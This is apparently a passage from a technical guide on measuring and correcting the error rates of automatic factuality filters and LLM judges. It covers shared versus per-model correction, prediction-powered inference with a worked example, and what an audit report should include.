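A filter's error rates can change when a different model writes the text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade the answers that two others, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The uncorrected grades put it 12 to 13 points behind, and correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind. The intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

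Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model and weakening any claim when the denominator is small or differs between models. This does not guarantee a good result. On mathematics questions, the shared correction still showed a gap of 6 to 9 points between two almost equally accurate models, although the error rates did not differ clearly.

*Verify with Caution* found similar problems with the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on text from six systems. It measured MiniCheck's error rates on one system and used them to estimate the share of unsupported sentences from the other five. The table shows how far the estimates were from the human figures, in percentage points, averaged over the choice of system.

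| Text | No correction | Correction formula | Threshold matched to the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula helped on only one of the four kinds of text. It did worst when the error rates came from GPT-3.5, the system with the fewest unsupported sentences. With those rates, the average error on CNN/DailyMail summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points, because there were too few unsupported sentences to estimate the specificity well.

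The method in the last column sets the threshold so that MiniCheck flags the same share of sentences as people do. This improved the estimates on all four kinds of text, but the threshold may work poorly for filtering, since false accepts and false rejects can cancel out in the total.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with automatic judgments of a much larger set. It does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A common version, PPI++, calculates

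support rate = H + λ × (A − B)

H is the share of labeled sentences that people judged to be supported, B is the share of labeled sentences that the filter accepts, and A is the share of unlabeled sentences that it accepts. The weight λ is usually between 0 and 1, and is close to 0 when the filter's decisions add little information.

Suppose readers judge 300 random sentences out of 10,000 and find 90% supported. The filter accepts 78% of those 300 and 80% of the other 9,700. The labeled sample seems slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate for all 10,000 should be above 90%. With the example filter's error rates, the best weight λ for the 2-point difference is about 0.28, which gives an estimate of 90% + 0.28 × 2 points, or about 90.6%.

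In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared PPI++ with the correction formula on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots. With 10% of the votes as labels, the average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for the formula. But PPI++ needs the labeled examples to be a random sample of the text being audited. Lee and colleagues show that standard prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labeled and new text have different support rates, while the correction formula stays accurate if sensitivity and specificity do not change.

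How much the filter adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its decisions and the human labels. With n labels among N sentences, the result is about as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

human labels alone. The example filter has a ρ² of only 0.17, so 300 labels are worth about 360. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4 and considers a checker below 0.2 not worth using for this purpose. The value is low here partly because so little of the text is unsupported.

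Arawjo also recommends labeling at least 30 randomly chosen texts from each group and sets 15 as the minimum. If the filter and the readers agree on every label, the method treats the filter as perfect. For this case, Arawjo provisionally suggests adding one invented false accept and one invented false reject, and disclosing them.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the correction within separate groups, which helps when a checker's accuracy differs between them. A small team that already samples by score gains little from this. After dividing the answers from the 19 question-answering systems into ten score bands, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

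### What to report

A reader needs enough information to run the same filter and judge its mistakes. The table shows what a report on the invented audit could include.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | RoBERTa-large trained on DocNLI, with the exact version |
| Label mapping | Which output means "entail", with the copied-sentence scores that confirm it |
| Input limit | 512 tokens for premise and hypothesis together |
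| Chunking | Source chunks of 450 tokens with a one-sentence overlap, highest score kept; generated text scored by sentence |
| Threshold and its origin | 0.5, chosen for the best balanced accuracy on 200 separate labeled sentences |
| Share removed | 20% (2,000 of 10,000 sentences) |
| Audit sample | 300 sentences, drawn at random within four score bands; number of readers and how often they agreed |
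| Unsupported share of accepted text | 2.6%, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.5% |
| Other error rates | 15% of supported sentences removed and 25% of unsupported sentences accepted, each with its interval |
| Support rate before filtering | 91.5% from the weighted human labels, with its interval; the filter accepted 80% |
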